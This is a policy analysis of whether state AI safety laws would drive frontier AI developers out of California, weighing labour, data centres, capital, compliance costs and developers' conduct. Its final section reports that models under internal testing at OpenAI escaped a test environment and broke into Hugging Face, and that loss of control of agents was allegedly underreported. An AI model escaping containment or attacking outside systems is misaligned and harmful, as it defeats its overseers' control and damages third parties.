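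A disclosure law like SB 53 doesn't reduce researchers' pay, so it would probably lead even fewer of them to move than a small tax increase would. A ban on certain experiments could matter more to researchers than money does, but the tax estimates don't measure that effect. Academic scientists in the study did not respond to personal taxes, possibly because they cared more about colleagues and prestige.

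### Non-competes and remote work

California law makes it risky for an employer to order its researchers to move. Non-compete agreements forbid employees to join a rival for some time after leaving, and California has refused to enforce most of them since 1872. An OpenAI researcher who doesn't want to live in Austin can resign and join Anthropic across town. Trade-secret law limits what information the researcher can take, but the new employer still gets their skill and experience.

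When a developer relocates, competitors that stay behind can recruit the employees who refuse to move. If a third of a training team refused, the company could lose people with rare experience to its closest rivals within weeks. There are no public data on how many frontier researchers would refuse.

The ban probably helps the cluster as well, since ideas spread when people change jobs. Michigan provides some evidence. It began enforcing non-competes in 1985, after its legislature repealed an old ban, apparently by accident. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found that the state's inventors then changed employers less often than inventors in states that kept their bans. Texas courts will enforce a reasonable non-compete, which might appeal to employers but would give researchers one more reason not to move there.

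Remote work could make all of this less important. A researcher can write code, start a training run and study the results from anywhere with a good connection, and the cluster is usually in another state anyway. But AI jobs in the United States and Canada are mostly in-office, according to CoStar News' *AI surge buoys offices* (2025), which reported an earlier CBRE survey.

Anthropic allows remote work with required travel for some jobs. One it has advertised is *Research Engineer, Universes*, which involves training models for long and difficult tasks. A company can use arrangements like this to keep a valued researcher who wants to leave California. Running a whole laboratory this way would be harder, because the company would lose much of the benefit of having people close together.

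Some work has to happen in a particular place. Technicians must be at the data centre to replace faulty chips and repair the cooling. Engineers who build robots or consumer devices need workshops, and Denain and Hutcheson found that OpenAI was hiring for both.

### Compute

The largest training sites are already outside California. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates their size from satellite images, permits and other records. The table uses figures from its *Data centers* to show the five largest sites in late November 2026, by the power available to their computers. Information on who uses each site comes from a June 2026 Epoch AI table.

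| Site | State | Users | Power for computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 MW |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW |
| Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW |

The June table covers about 50 American sites, including some still under construction. None is in California or Illinois, so every site it lists for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta is outside the company's home state. One of Anthropic's, Lake Mariner, is in New York. By late November, Epoch was tracking 15 sites in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa.

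In September 2026, Epoch's database included only an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It concentrates on facilities that opened in 2024 or later and will need at least about 100 megawatts, so it could miss smaller or older clusters in California. Developers also use these sites to run finished models for customers, and outsiders can't tell how much of each site is used for training.

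A limit on training runs inside California would probably affect very little frontier training today. It might affect experiments on smaller clusters, if developers keep any in the state. A similar limit in Texas or Ohio would affect far more frontier training, even though the developers' headquarters are in California.

Developers chose these places mainly for power and land. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that the largest site will be Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, at 2,263 megawatts in 2028. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Few places can supply that much electricity quickly and cheaply, and industrial power costs far more in California than in Texas.

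Construction is moving towards places that had few data centres until recently. Bisnow, a property news service, cites figures from the property firm JLL showing more than 35 gigawatts under construction in North America, nearly as much as the 39 gigawatts already there. West Texas, Tennessee, Wisconsin and Ohio have gained the most.

A developer can shift much of its computing to another state within a few years by building its next data centres there, because the largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years. Data centres that are already finished stay where they are.

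How quickly a developer can leave an existing site depends on its contract. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the finance newsletter capefearadvisors, describes two very different examples from company filings. Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. TeraWulf has leased out about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky site for twenty years, and the newsletter also counts this lease among Anthropic's commitments. If Tennessee passed a rule that Anthropic disliked, the company could leave SpaceX's Colossus site within months, provided it found enough computing elsewhere, but it would have much less freedom to leave the Kentucky site.

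### Tax exemptions and local votes

Data centres seem unusually sensitive to taxes. Virginia exempts qualifying data centres from sales tax on servers and other equipment. In 2019 the state's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission estimated that 90 percent of the investment by companies receiving the exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. By comparison, the economist Timothy Bartik concluded in a 2018 review that ordinary business incentives change between 2 and 25 percent of recipients' location decisions.

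The difference makes sense because so much of a data centre's cost is equipment, which the owner replaces every few years. A 6 percent sales tax on $10 billion of chips would be $600 million, while SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

JLARC's figure is an estimate, because nobody can observe where the companies would have built if Virginia had offered nothing. It also predates the AI boom. A developer that urgently needs electricity may now accept a higher tax bill to get connected sooner, and many other states offer similar exemptions. The estimate is good evidence that a state can influence where data centres go, but not that research staff would follow them.

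Local opposition, however, is making data centres harder to build in some places. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data-centre construction. They sided against data centres in nearly every case, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026), which used CNBC's count. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026) reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

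These rules apply only in the places that passed them, so a company that loses a vote can look for land in the next county. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, so 41 measures leave plenty of other places to build, though far fewer counties have a gigawatt of power to spare. The votes are only a month old, and it is too early to measure how much construction they have moved. If many more places pass similar measures, local voters may restrict developers' choice of sites more than any state AI law does.

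### Capital and legal domicile

AI investment is even more concentrated than AI staff. According to CBRE, AI companies have raised $578 billion in venture capital since 2019, about 80 percent of which went to the Bay Area. PwC's *Markets to Watch* puts San Francisco's share of worldwide venture funding for AI and machine learning at roughly 54 percent in 2026. It also reports that four companies received 86 percent of the funding in the first three quarters.

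San Francisco's share of AI funding is much larger than its share of AI companies. It has 70 of the world's 500 most capitalised AI firms, or 14 percent, according to Site Selection's *Bay Area Bonanza*. If one very large firm moved its headquarters to Texas, California's share of AI funding could fall sharply even if most of the industry stayed.

Young companies have much more reason than frontier developers to stay near their investors, who often want to meet founders in person and sit on their boards. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It has also applied to list its shares on Nasdaq, where investors anywhere can buy them. A move to Seattle would hardly deter someone who wants to invest in Anthropic. Capital is therefore highly mobile for the largest developers, but it gives them little reason to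 move.

Legal domicile is even easier to move. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its planned share sale, lists Delaware as the company's state of incorporation and San Francisco as the address of its main offices, so its legal home is already separate from its place of work.

Anthropic would need approval from its board and shareholders to move its legal home to Texas. After the share sale, a company controlled by the seven co-founders will have 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, so they could probably get the move approved. The move would change shareholders' rights under corporate law, but the work would stay in California.

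### Another state or another country

Moving research to another American state would be much easier for a developer than moving it to a foreign country. Among cities in states without a frontier AI law, Seattle is probably the strongest candidate, since it has the third-largest group of AI workers and OpenAI and Anthropic already employ people there. Dallas has nearly 30,000 AI workers, and CBRE ranks Austin fifth in North America for technology talent. But Austin is not among the ten largest AI job markets, so a frontier laboratory there would have to bring in or train more of its staff.

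Federal law is the same in every state. A developer can ship chips from Ohio to Texas without an export licence, and its American staff can move without a visa. Foreign employees on some work visas would need new paperwork if their workplace changed, but they could normally keep their jobs.

A developer that moved abroad would depend on decisions that no state controls. Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation?* (2024) pointed out that a state cannot impose export controls on AI chips or change visa rules for skilled workers. Only the federal government has those powers, and it could block a developer from sending its best chips to a new foreign site.

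Where developers can train frontier models depends heavily on access to American chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, China, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. A country that Washington refuses to supply would be a very poor place to train a frontier model.

Some countries do get the chips. Epoch AI's June table projects that the Emirati company G42's site for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates will have the computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips by 2028. Colossus 2 had the equivalent of about 1.5 million in late November. The table also lists large sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Portugal. So a developer could train abroad on a large scale if Washington allowed it. But *AI data center build advances at full speed* (Arnold, 2026) estimates that the United States still had about three quarters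 of the data-centre capacity under construction worldwide in September 2025.

Visas can discourage or encourage a move abroad. An American team that moved to London would need British permission to work there, and their families would have to accept a much bigger change than moving to Seattle. But a foreign office can employ people who can't get an American visa. Toronto has 33,419 AI workers, almost as many as Washington, D.C. If a developer opened a laboratory there, American immigration policy might be a bigger reason than California's policies.

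Security is the strongest reason for an American developer to keep its main laboratory at home. Anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without paying to train it. If the laboratory were abroad, a foreign government would have legal power over the buildings and staff that protect the weights. Moving could also make it harder to work for the American military and intelligence agencies. Denain and Hutcheson found that OpenAI and Anthropic were both recruiting people to sell to national security customers.

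## When would leaving cost a developer less than complying?

Anthropic could probably move its San Francisco researchers to Seattle, but it would gain from doing so only if the move saved more than it cost. For any developer, the savings are the compliance costs it escapes over the coming years, and the costs are the one-off expense of moving plus the value of the work it loses because its staff are less productive in the new place.

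### The decision rule

The calculation uses six quantities:

- C is what a state's rule costs the developer each year.
- E is the part of C that would end if the developer moved.
- M is the one-off cost of moving.
- L is the value of the work lost each year because staff are less productive.
- P is the yearly profit from customers in the state.
- A turns a yearly sum into its present value, which is what the whole stream of payments is worth today. Over T years at a discount rate of r, A = (1 − (1 + r)^−T) / r.

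The developer gains by relocating if A × E > M + A × L. Dividing both sides by A gives E > M/A + L, where M/A is the cost of the move per year.

A high enough compliance cost will justify a move under a location-based rule, where E equals C, but no compliance cost will under a market-based rule, where E is zero. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, which opposes state AI laws, Crenshaw and Richards (2025) likewise say that the most restrictive state laws effectively bind national businesses "no matter where they're headquartered".

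Withdrawing from a state's market makes sense only if C > P. If a law covers both work and sales in the state, the developer would also have to move to avoid the law, so leaving makes sense only if C > P + M/A + L. SB 53 probably works this way for a company in San Francisco, because the company would still meet the law's definition of a frontier developer after it stopped selling to Californians.

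### What compliance costs

Good estimates of C are scarce. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) estimated what SB 53 would cost the state but not what it would cost developers. The state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on eight employees to review incident reports and enforce the law. If eight people could do that for all large developers, a single developer probably doesn't need a big department to write its own reports.

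The nearest thing to an estimate for developers is in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) by Will Rinehart, a critic of these laws at the American Enterprise Institute. He asked several language models to read the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours compliance would take. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. The version they read was more demanding than the final act.

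At Anthropic's staff costs, each of those hours would cost about $600. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports personnel expenses of $3.152 billion for the first half of 2026, or about $1.2 million a year for each of the 5,300 employees. At $600 an hour, complying with the RAISE Act would cost between $640,000 and $1.7 million in the first year, and less than $1 million a year afterwards.

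A language model's guess about paperwork is weak evidence, and Rinehart acknowledged that the models disagreed widely. He had used the method before, in an AEI study titled *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart 2025), on a proposed federal rule that would have made AI developers report to the Commerce Department. He concluded that officials systematically underestimate compliance costs, but the study's first-year figures hardly support this. The official estimate was 333 hours, while ChatGPT's was 280, Grok's was 380 and Claude's was 1,140, so only Claude's was far above the government's.

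Rinehart also used language models to estimate the cost of complying with California's AB 1018, a bill about automated decisions in areas like hiring. *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (2025) puts that cost at $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years. The bill has little to do with frontier safety, but the yearly cost is again below $1 million.

Estimates for the EU's AI Act are much larger. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that the act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17 percent to development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17 percent to a 2021 publication by Laurer and colleagues. In 2021 the act was still a proposal aimed mainly at risky uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and the EU had not yet added its duties for general-purpose models. The percentage is also implausibly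 high for a frontier developer. Anthropic's operating expenses were about $17 billion in the first half of 2026, and 17 percent of that is $2.9 billion, nearly as much as it spent on its entire staff.

In deciding whether to leave, a developer needs to count only the costs a law adds to what it would do anyway. Senator Scott Wiener's office says SB 53 codifies the developers' voluntary commitments. Wiener has an interest in making his bill seem inexpensive, but its text supports the claim. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a developer can publish the required release information in a system card, the long safety document that the major developers already publish with a new model. The committee also noted that the legislature had dropped a requirement for outside audits, so the fees for Illinois's audits are probably the largest unknown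 in the cost of the three state laws.

### Why small firms' costs don't carry over

A fixed cost is the same for companies of any size, while a proportional cost grows with revenue, staff or the number of products. Writing a safety framework is mostly a fixed cost. Fixed costs can ruin a start-up but be negligible for a frontier developer, which is why the most alarming figures in this debate come from small firms.

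In a January 2026 commentary for Fortune, James Richardson and Eric Tanenblatt of the law firm Dentons wrote that the self-driving start-up PerceptIn budgeted $10,000 for compliance but paid more than $344,000 per deployment, a figure that has been widely repeated. That was over twice its research and development costs, and the company closed in late 2025. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so it can't have contributed.

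If Anthropic had to pay $344,000 for each of twenty model releases in a year, the total would be $6.9 million, which is less than the company took in during an average hour of the third quarter of 2026.

Richardson and Tanenblatt also cite Harvard Kennedy School researchers, who found that a 200 percent rise in fixed compliance costs would turn a start-up's 13 percent operating margin into a 7 percent loss. This is possible only if the start-up was already spending about a tenth of its revenue on compliance. If Anthropic spent $10 million a year, that would be about 0.015 percent of its revenue, and tripling it would reduce its margin by 0.03 percentage points. The two lawyers accept this difference between large and small firms. They object that state rules protect the big companies, for which the rules are "a manageable cost of doing business". That is a serious objection to badly designed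 rules, but it implies that the big companies have little reason to leave.

### A worked example

Anthropic is the easiest developer to use as an example because it published its accounts before selling shares in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of the year. Mowshowitz reports that about half of that, $16.8 billion, came in the third quarter. The example uses four times the third-quarter figure, $67.2 billion, as a year's revenue.

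| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $67 billion | Third quarter of 2026, times four |
| California's share of revenue | 10 percent | Assumption |
| Profit lost per dollar of lost sales | 25 cents | Estimate from first-half accounts |
| Employees in California | 3,500 | Assumption, about two thirds of the total |
| Staff cost per employee | $1.19 million a year | First half of 2026, times two, divided by current staff |
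| Productivity lost by moving to Seattle | 6 percent | Rough estimate from research on inventors |
| Cost of moving one employee | $250,000, with a range of $100,000 to $500,000 | Assumption |
| Compliance with all three state laws | $10 million a year | Assumption |
| Period and discount rate | 5 years at 10 percent, so A is 3.8 | Assumption |

The compliance budget is about six times the highest estimate of first-year costs under the RAISE Act, to leave room for the Illinois audits. The moving cost per employee is meant to cover relocation packages, retention bonuses, and rent on empty offices.

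California's share of Anthropic's revenue is a guess. The state produces about a seventh of US output, but Anthropic also sells abroad. The true share could easily be higher than the guess, because many technology companies are Californian and Anthropic depends heavily on large customers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that its five biggest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue.

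The profit figure comes from Franzen (2026), *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, which breaks down Anthropic's costs for the first half of the year. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships, and took in $16.3 billion in revenue. If both costs fell in proportion to lost sales, it would still lose about 26 cents of profit for each dollar of revenue it gave up. In practice it would lose more, because training a model costs the same with or without Californian customers.

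With these inputs, moving 3,500 people would cost $875 million, or about $230 million a year when spread over five years. Lost productivity would cost another $250 million a year. Relocation would therefore pay only if it saved more than about $480 million a year in compliance costs, 48 times the assumed budget.

Leaving the California market would cost Anthropic about $1.7 billion a year in profit. To escape a law that covers both work and sales in the state, it would also have to move its work elsewhere, so leaving would make sense only if compliance cost more than about $2.2 billion a year.

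Saving $10 million a year for five years is worth about $38 million today. Even if moving freed Anthropic from all three laws, that would cover less than $11,000 in moving costs per Californian employee. If the move cost nothing, a productivity loss of a quarter of one percent would still cancel the savings.

The next table changes one assumption at a time to show its effect on the break-even point for relocation.

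| Change | Compliance cost at which relocation pays |
|---|---|
| None | $480 million a year |
| Moving costs $100,000 per employee | $340 million |
| Moving costs $500,000 per employee | $710 million |
| No loss of productivity | $230 million |
| Productivity falls by 12 percent | $730 million |
| Costs spread over ten years | $390 million |
| Lost work valued at revenue per employee, not pay | $1.6 billion |

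The value of the lost work matters most. The central case assumes that an employee's work is worth what the company pays for it, about $1.2 million a year, but Anthropic's revenue per employee was more than $6.6 million over the previous twelve months. For market withdrawal, the break-even point depends mainly on California's share of revenue. It is about $840 million a year if that share is 5 percent and $3.4 billion if it is 20 percent.

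None of these changes brings the break-even point anywhere near $10 million.

The example leaves out data centres because Anthropic's large ones are already outside California. But the cost of leaving a data centre would matter under a location-based rule in Tennessee, where the company rents computing from SpaceX. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimates that an emergency move off those machines would cost $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, technical changes and slower service. Spread over five years, that is roughly $800 million to $1.3 billion a year. An orderly move at the end of the contract would cost much less, so a company with a few years' notice might leave to avoid a much smaller compliance cost.

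Charges proportional to revenue could cost a developer more than paperwork does. The location-based ballot initiative that the Legislative Analyst's Office reviewed would charge companies up to 0.5 percent of their California revenue each year. In this example that is $34 million, well short of $480 million. But the initiative would also allow fines of up to 20 percent of California revenue for some violations, or about $1.3 billion, and would let a state commission delay increases in a company's AI capabilities.

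### The cost of delay

Delay can cost a frontier developer far more than paperwork does, because customers switch quickly to a better model. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 150 percent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but by only 45 percent in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to Anthropic's models comparing badly for a time with those of OpenAI and others, although seasonal demand may also have contributed.

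Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's monthly revenue grew by an average of about $580 million a month. If a late release postponed one month of that growth and the company then caught up immediately, it would lose $580 million in sales and about $145 million in profit, which is more than fourteen years of paperwork at $10 million a year. At that rate, two days of delay would cost about as much as a year of paperwork. If the company instead stayed a month behind for a full year, it would lose about $1.7 billion in profit.

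These figures are rough and assume that growth depends on new models. Operating profit gives a similar result. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, reports $974 million for the second quarter, or about $325 million a month.

The existing state laws should cause almost no delay. Under SB 53, a developer can publish its report on the day it releases the model, without waiting for a reply. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law focuses on duties at deployment. Some of SB 1047's duties would have applied before training began, so a developer that wasn't ready could have lost time.

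If California made developers wait a month for approval to sell a new model there, a company could release it elsewhere first. In the example, the delay in California would cost at most $140 million in profit, and probably much less, since Californians could keep using the older model.

The most plausible reason to relocate is to avoid delays that California imposes only on research done in the state. If each month of delay cost $145 million, relocation would save money once the delays exceeded about three months a year. If each month cost $1.7 billion, little more than a week a year would be enough. The proposed initiative would give its commission the power to impose this kind of delay, though only in limited circumstances. Delays to research could also be more harmful than delays to sales. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and under such a plan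 a month lost early on could put a company further behind its competitors later.

A federal order can impose delays that a developer could not avoid by moving elsewhere in the country. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, this amounted to an order to withdraw the model from the public entirely.

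### Liability and secrets

A budget also leaves out the small chance of a very large loss. The simplest way to include it in C is to multiply the extra probability of a judgment by its size. If a state's liability rule added a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of a $50 billion judgment, the expected cost would be $50 million a year. That is five times the paperwork budget but only about a tenth of what would justify relocation in the example.

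Companies may fear such a loss more than its average cost suggests, particularly if they can't insure against it. Dina reports a warning in Anthropic's share filing that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. But Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put the company's value at its IPO at $1.5 trillion. A $50 billion judgment would be about 3 percent of that, though it would bankrupt almost any start-up.

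Franzen reports that Anthropic, in its contracts with some outside evaluators, has voluntarily accepted uncapped liability for certain claims by third parties. The three state laws add little to this risk because their penalties are capped.

Executives may also weigh the risks to themselves. Under the proposed California initiative, some wilful violations would be felonies carrying two to six years in prison, and certain executives could owe up to $1 million for each knowing violation. A chief executive who took that threat seriously might favour a move even if it left shareholders worse off.

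Disclosure hurts a developer if it helps a competitor. If a published training method let a rival catch up by a month, that could hurt Anthropic as much as a month's delay. SB 53 reduces this risk by letting developers remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, as long as they describe the type of information removed and keep the full version for five years. Reports on models used only inside the company go to the state confidentially. Someone could still leak them, but leaving California would remove that risk only if it also ended the duty to file.

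### Fear of stricter rules

A developer might reasonably move because of a law that a state has not passed yet. Suppose Anthropic sees a 30 percent chance that California will adopt a location-based rule that would cost it $1 billion a year. The expected cost is $300 million a year, which is not enough to justify a move in the example. At 60 percent, the expected cost is $600 million a year, which by this simple calculation is enough to justify moving.

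Even then, waiting may be better, because a company that waits to see whether the rule passes has a 40 percent chance of never having to move. Moving early makes more sense if the rule could take effect within weeks, or if moving later would cost much more. The cost may well rise that much for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, which EconoTimes reports had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by September 2026.

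The same growth means the company could protect itself more cheaply by hiring in other cities. At least four fifths of its staff joined in those 21 months, so at that pace new hires could change where most of its people work within a few years. Someone hired in Seattle would not have to sell a house in San Francisco or leave a team there. On the example's assumptions, the company would give up about $71,000 a year in productivity for each such hire. It would save nothing under the present laws, but it would have fewer people to move if California later restricted research itself.

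## What have frontier developers done since states began to regulate them?

No frontier developer has announced that it is moving its laboratories out of California because of an AI safety law. California's SB 53 has been in effect since January 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta still have their headquarters in the Bay Area. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now belongs to a company based in Texas, but that happened through a merger. The most serious talk of leaving came from OpenAI in 2025, during a dispute about charity law.

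### OpenAI and the attorney general

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit arm to raise money. By 2025 it wanted to put a new for-profit company at the centre of the business, and a $19 billion funding deal depended on the change. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in the state, so he could object. Meta had urged him in December 2024 to stop the conversion, according to The Markup (2025), and a coalition of foundations, nonprofits and labour unions wanted him to check that the plan obeyed charity law. OpenAI (2025) replied in a May 2025 letter to Bonta that it was meeting its legal obligations.

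In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the company's restructuring. A spokesperson said there were no concrete plans to move, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. The reported discussions were private, and OpenAI never publicly threatened to leave.

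Leaving California probably would not have helped OpenAI. It was already a Delaware corporation, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had authority over out-of-state nonprofits that did business or held assets in the state. If OpenAI had moved its head office to Texas, it would still have had to account for the charitable assets it had built up over the years.

The two sides settled in October. About two weeks earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had assured Bonta that the company would stay and expand, according to Asianet Newsable, citing another Wall Street Journal report. On 28 October Bonta announced that he had secured "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Newsom had signed SB 53 four weeks before, so the commitment suggests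 that the new law had not made OpenAI want to leave.

The promise is weaker than Bonta's statement suggests. In the signed agreement (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), OpenAI agrees to keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the for-profit company in California. But this is subject to the directors' duties under Delaware law, and OpenAI can move either headquarters after giving 21 days' notice. The agreement also states that OpenAI will hire more people in the state, but gives no number. OpenAI could keep its headquarters in San Francisco and put most of its new researchers in Seattle without breaking the promise.

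Bonta also used charity law to get safety commitments. A committee of the nonprofit's board can stop a model's release, and OpenAI must tell the attorney general before making material changes to the committee's authority. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* reports that critics doubted the committee would be independent, since the same people can sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. SB 53 gives the state nothing comparable to these commitments, but OpenAI accepted them and stayed in California.

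### Compliance with SB 53

All five developers had published some kind of safety framework before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic and OpenAI did so in 2023, Google DeepMind in 2024, and Meta and xAI in 2025. In December 2025, Anthropic added a framework written for the California law. The main change under SB 53 was that the developers had to follow the frameworks they published.

OpenAI may have broken that requirement. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework, which commits it to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without assigning any tiers.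 The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges at least three violations.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. It had tested the models against its Preparedness Framework, an older internal policy which, the Midas Project points out, has no assessment for loss of control. No court has decided who is right. If a court found three violations, the fines would total at most $3 million. With penalties that low, a developer that finds a state rule annoying can comply loosely, which is much cheaper than moving.

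SB 53 also did not cover the most serious known incident of the year. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself because it fell outside the law's rules on disclosure and enforcement, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that Senator Wiener called the gap a mistake.

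Bonta instead sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance law, both much older than the AI industry. According to the lawsuit, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 AI agents took part in the July attack over two and a half days. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. OpenAI has said that the attack did not affect its customers' data or its services.

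In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta argues that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to end the practices. The orders could matter most to a developer racing its rivals, because they could slow testing.

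OpenAI could not easily escape this case by moving. A court order would bind the company wherever it had its offices, and part of the case is the allegation that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about safety. However, testing future models in another state might weaken California's claim in a later case. The lawsuit is less than three weeks old, so the fact that OpenAI has not moved since then does not show how it will respond.

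### Headquarters and offices

xAI merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI in July, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. SpaceX has its headquarters at Starbase, Texas. On paper, then, a frontier developer came under a Texan parent a month after SB 53 took effect. But Musk justified the merger mainly by a plan to build data centres in space. xAI's main office before the merger was in Palo Alto, and a new parent company does not by itself move the people who work there.

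Musk had moved three other headquarters from California to Texas, and he did not cite AI rules as a reason for any of the moves. Tesla's move in 2021 followed a dispute over the closure of its Californian factory during the pandemic, according to Mossdorf in *Missing Link*. In July 2024 Musk announced that SpaceX and the social network X would leave as well. He said the final straw was a new California law that stops school districts from forcing staff to tell parents about a pupil's gender identity or sexual orientation.

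Elon Musk's companies kept much of their work in California even as they moved their headquarters away. When X closed its San Francisco office in September 2024, it sent the staff to offices in San Jose and Palo Alto, the latter shared with xAI. Tesla opened a global engineering headquarters in Palo Alto in 2023, less than two years after moving its official headquarters to Austin. Musk has been the owner most ready to leave California, but in August 2024, the month after he announced that X and SpaceX would move their headquarters, he supported SB 1047, the toughest AI safety bill that the state's legislature has passed.

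Musk's moves support the warning that an owner may leave a state because he dislikes its politics. In a similar but smaller step, Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2025 that Meta would move its content moderation teams from California to Texas, where he thought people would worry less about the teams' bias. The plan did not include Meta's AI researchers.

Other companies gave more ordinary reasons for moving to Texas. Hewlett Packard Enterprise blamed property prices, and Oracle said flexible working had made a large Californian headquarters unnecessary. Mossdorf cites a property company's count of 135 firms that have moved their headquarters to Texas in recent years. About 56 of them (41.8 percent) came from California, but few of those have left Silicon Valley completely.

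Frontier developers have mainly been adding offices. Anthropic and OpenAI have opened offices in Europe and Asia since 2023, largely to be near customers. The Bay Area also kept adding AI workers quickly in the year to June 2026, and SB 53 was in force for half that year.

### Lawsuits against state laws

xAI has responded to unwelcome state laws by going to court. Its first target was a California law that makes developers disclose what is in their training data. A federal district court refused to block the law, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

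On 27 July 2026 xAI sued Minnesota, arguing that the state's ban on "nudification" restricts free speech. Nudification is the use of AI to turn an ordinary picture of someone into a realistic nude. The ban took effect on 1 August and carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that on 4 September the judge refused to suspend the law during the case, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed to sue, and that xAI appealed the same day.

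Neither law is a frontier safety law. Both apply to products, so moving an office out of Palo Alto would not help xAI with either. xAI could have blocked image editing for users in Minnesota, but a court victory would remove Minnesota's law altogether and might discourage other states from copying it. A lawsuit also costs far less than withdrawing from several states.

### From opposing state rules to asking for them

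In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, which would have made a separate California standard largely redundant. The same year its policy chief, Chris Lehane, wrote approvingly of proposals in Congress to suspend state AI laws. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave tens of millions of dollars to Leading the Future, a political committee that opposed state AI laws.

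A year later, on 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter by extending it to models still in training or testing and requiring developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. The proposal came about a month after the attack on Hugging Face. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major laboratory to ask for changes to the law. OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass an outsider's security and expose the outsider's confidential information. An agent that damaged only OpenAI's own systems would not seem to count.

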